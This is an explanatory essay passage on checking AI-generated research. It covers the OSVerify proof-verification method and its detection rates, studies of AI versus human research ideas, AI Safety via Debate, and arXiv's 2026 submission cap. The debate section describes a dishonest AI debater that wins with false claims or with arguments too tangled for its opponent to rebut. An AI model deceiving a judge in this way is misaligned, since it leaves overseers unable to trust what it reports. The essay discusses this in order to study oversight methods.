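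Asking a model to judge a whole proof works poorly. An alternative, OSVerify, splits the job in two, on the idea that checking a specific suspected error is easier than finding one. The first part searches the whole proof, each half and each quarter for possible errors. The second part takes one suspected error at a time and judges, in 16 separate attempts, whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if it confirms a single error.

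The table gives the share of wrong proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. The researchers chose a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, as the judge to imitate one facing problems it could not reliably solve. The Putnam100 problems come from a student competition, and the FirstProof-Eval problems come from mathematical research.

| Method | Putnam100 | FirstProof-Eval |
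|---|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole proof | 0% | 0% |
| Sixteen votes on the whole proof | 38% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 58% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 90% | 62% |

The zeros mean that a single judgement rejected more than 5% of the correct proofs, so it could not meet the limit. Extra votes helped at first, but the benefit levelled off. The researchers chose each method's threshold using the same proofs they scored it on, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should.

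The average number of proofs an expert must read to find one right one is

1 + (1 − p)f/(pt)

where p is the share of candidates that are right. This is 1 divided by the precision. Suppose that one candidate in 100 is right. With t = 0.95, the voting method's f of 0.64 on research proofs means about 68 readings for each right proof, and the best method's f of 0.38 means about 40. That is a useful saving. If one candidate in 10,000 is right, the best method still leaves nearly 4,000 readings, or about 11 years at one a day.

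Stronger models make better judges. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with leading models on 11 mathematics manuscripts from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one, which experts confirmed. The main results still held after corrections. In another paper, on a number theory conjecture that had been open for more than 50 years, OSVerify found an error that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

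A search like this might have caught Hsu's argument about operators at distant points, because that was a specific wrong step. It would have helped less with Gunnar Nordström's theory of gravity, which had no wrong step but made false predictions.

### Ideas before and after the work

Judges often have to assess research even earlier, when it is only a proposal. Chenglei Si and colleagues tested how reliable these judgements are. In their first study, experts in natural language processing rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written them, and judged the AI's ideas more novel.

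In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang then had the ideas carried out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a human expert or the AI. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. The AI's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

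The sample was small and the model is old, so current models might show a smaller gap. But the proposal ratings were skewed towards the AI's ideas, and a search that kept only the top-rated proposals would have favoured those ideas for strengths that did not hold up in the finished papers. Reviewers of those papers could see results and experimental weaknesses that a proposal doesn't reveal. In this field a few months of work exposes the difference, but nobody could have run the equivalent comparison on theories of gravity in 1913, because astronomers did not measure the bending of starlight until 1919.

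### Debate in front of a weaker judge

If a judge can't find the flaw in an argument, a second AI might point it out. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs defend opposing answers in front of a human, who picks the winner. Training rewards the AI that wins. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

Debate can in principle handle problems beyond NP. For example, no short certificate is known in general for showing that no assignment satisfies a list of clauses. In a debate, one AI claims that the list is unsatisfiable and the other tries to find an assignment that satisfies it. The judge can quickly check any assignment the second AI offers. If none works, the judge has good reason to believe the claim, as long as the second AI would have found a satisfying assignment if there were one.

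With more rounds, a judge can handle harder questions, such as whether White can force a win in a board game within a fixed number of moves. A written proof might have to give White's answer to every possible line of play. If Black has 30 choices at each of ten turns, that is about 6 × 10¹⁴ lines. In a debate, one AI plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge looks only at the game they play. Irving and colleagues showed that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most theorists think it is much larger.

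Real debaters don't play perfectly. If neither AI can find the satisfying assignment, a false claim wins. A dishonest debater can also give an argument so long and tangled that the opponent knows it must contain a mistake but can't say where.

Experiments so far are encouraging for questions about a text that the judge cannot read. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that was hidden from the judge. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. But the debaters could read and quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found more mixed results on tasks where the judge had all the information from the start.

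Debaters arguing about a new physical theory may have nothing to quote. Suppose two AIs had debated in 1905 whether moving clocks run slow. One could have derived everything from κ = 1/c² and the other from κ = 0, each without contradicting itself. The theorem about PSPACE covers questions whose answers follow from the information given, and the value of κ did not follow from any measurement made by then. A debate in 1906 could have gone worse, because the side arguing against relativity could have quoted Kaufmann's results accurately, and the other side could only have replied with Planck's suspicion that the experiment was flawed.

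Debate could still help physicists decide what to measure. Two AIs defending rival theories each have a reason to look for the prediction on which the other's theory is most likely to fail, and the judge could then ask for an experiment to test it.

### More candidates than reviewers

Terence Tao has argued that AI has made ideas so easy to generate that checking them is now the bottleneck. The studies above support him, since even testing the AI's answers took a great deal of expert time. Ansari and colleagues had several dozen physicists but could examine only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems because they lacked experts in the remaining subfields. Nie and colleagues cite the mathematician Henry Cohn, who warned on Tao's blog in September 2026 that people who release AI-generated solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly push a lot of work onto other researchers.

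The claim fits mathematics better than fundamental physics. Proof assistants can do part of the checking in mathematics, so faster computers and better software will speed up verification. Physicists were waiting decades for experiments long before AI started writing theories, and more reviewers would not have helped them detect gravitational waves sooner.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the website where physicists and mathematicians post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, described the cap as a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

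The cap applies to good and bad papers alike, so it raises the share of correct results only if authors hold back their weaker work. If they held papers back at random, that share would stay the same. Submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education.
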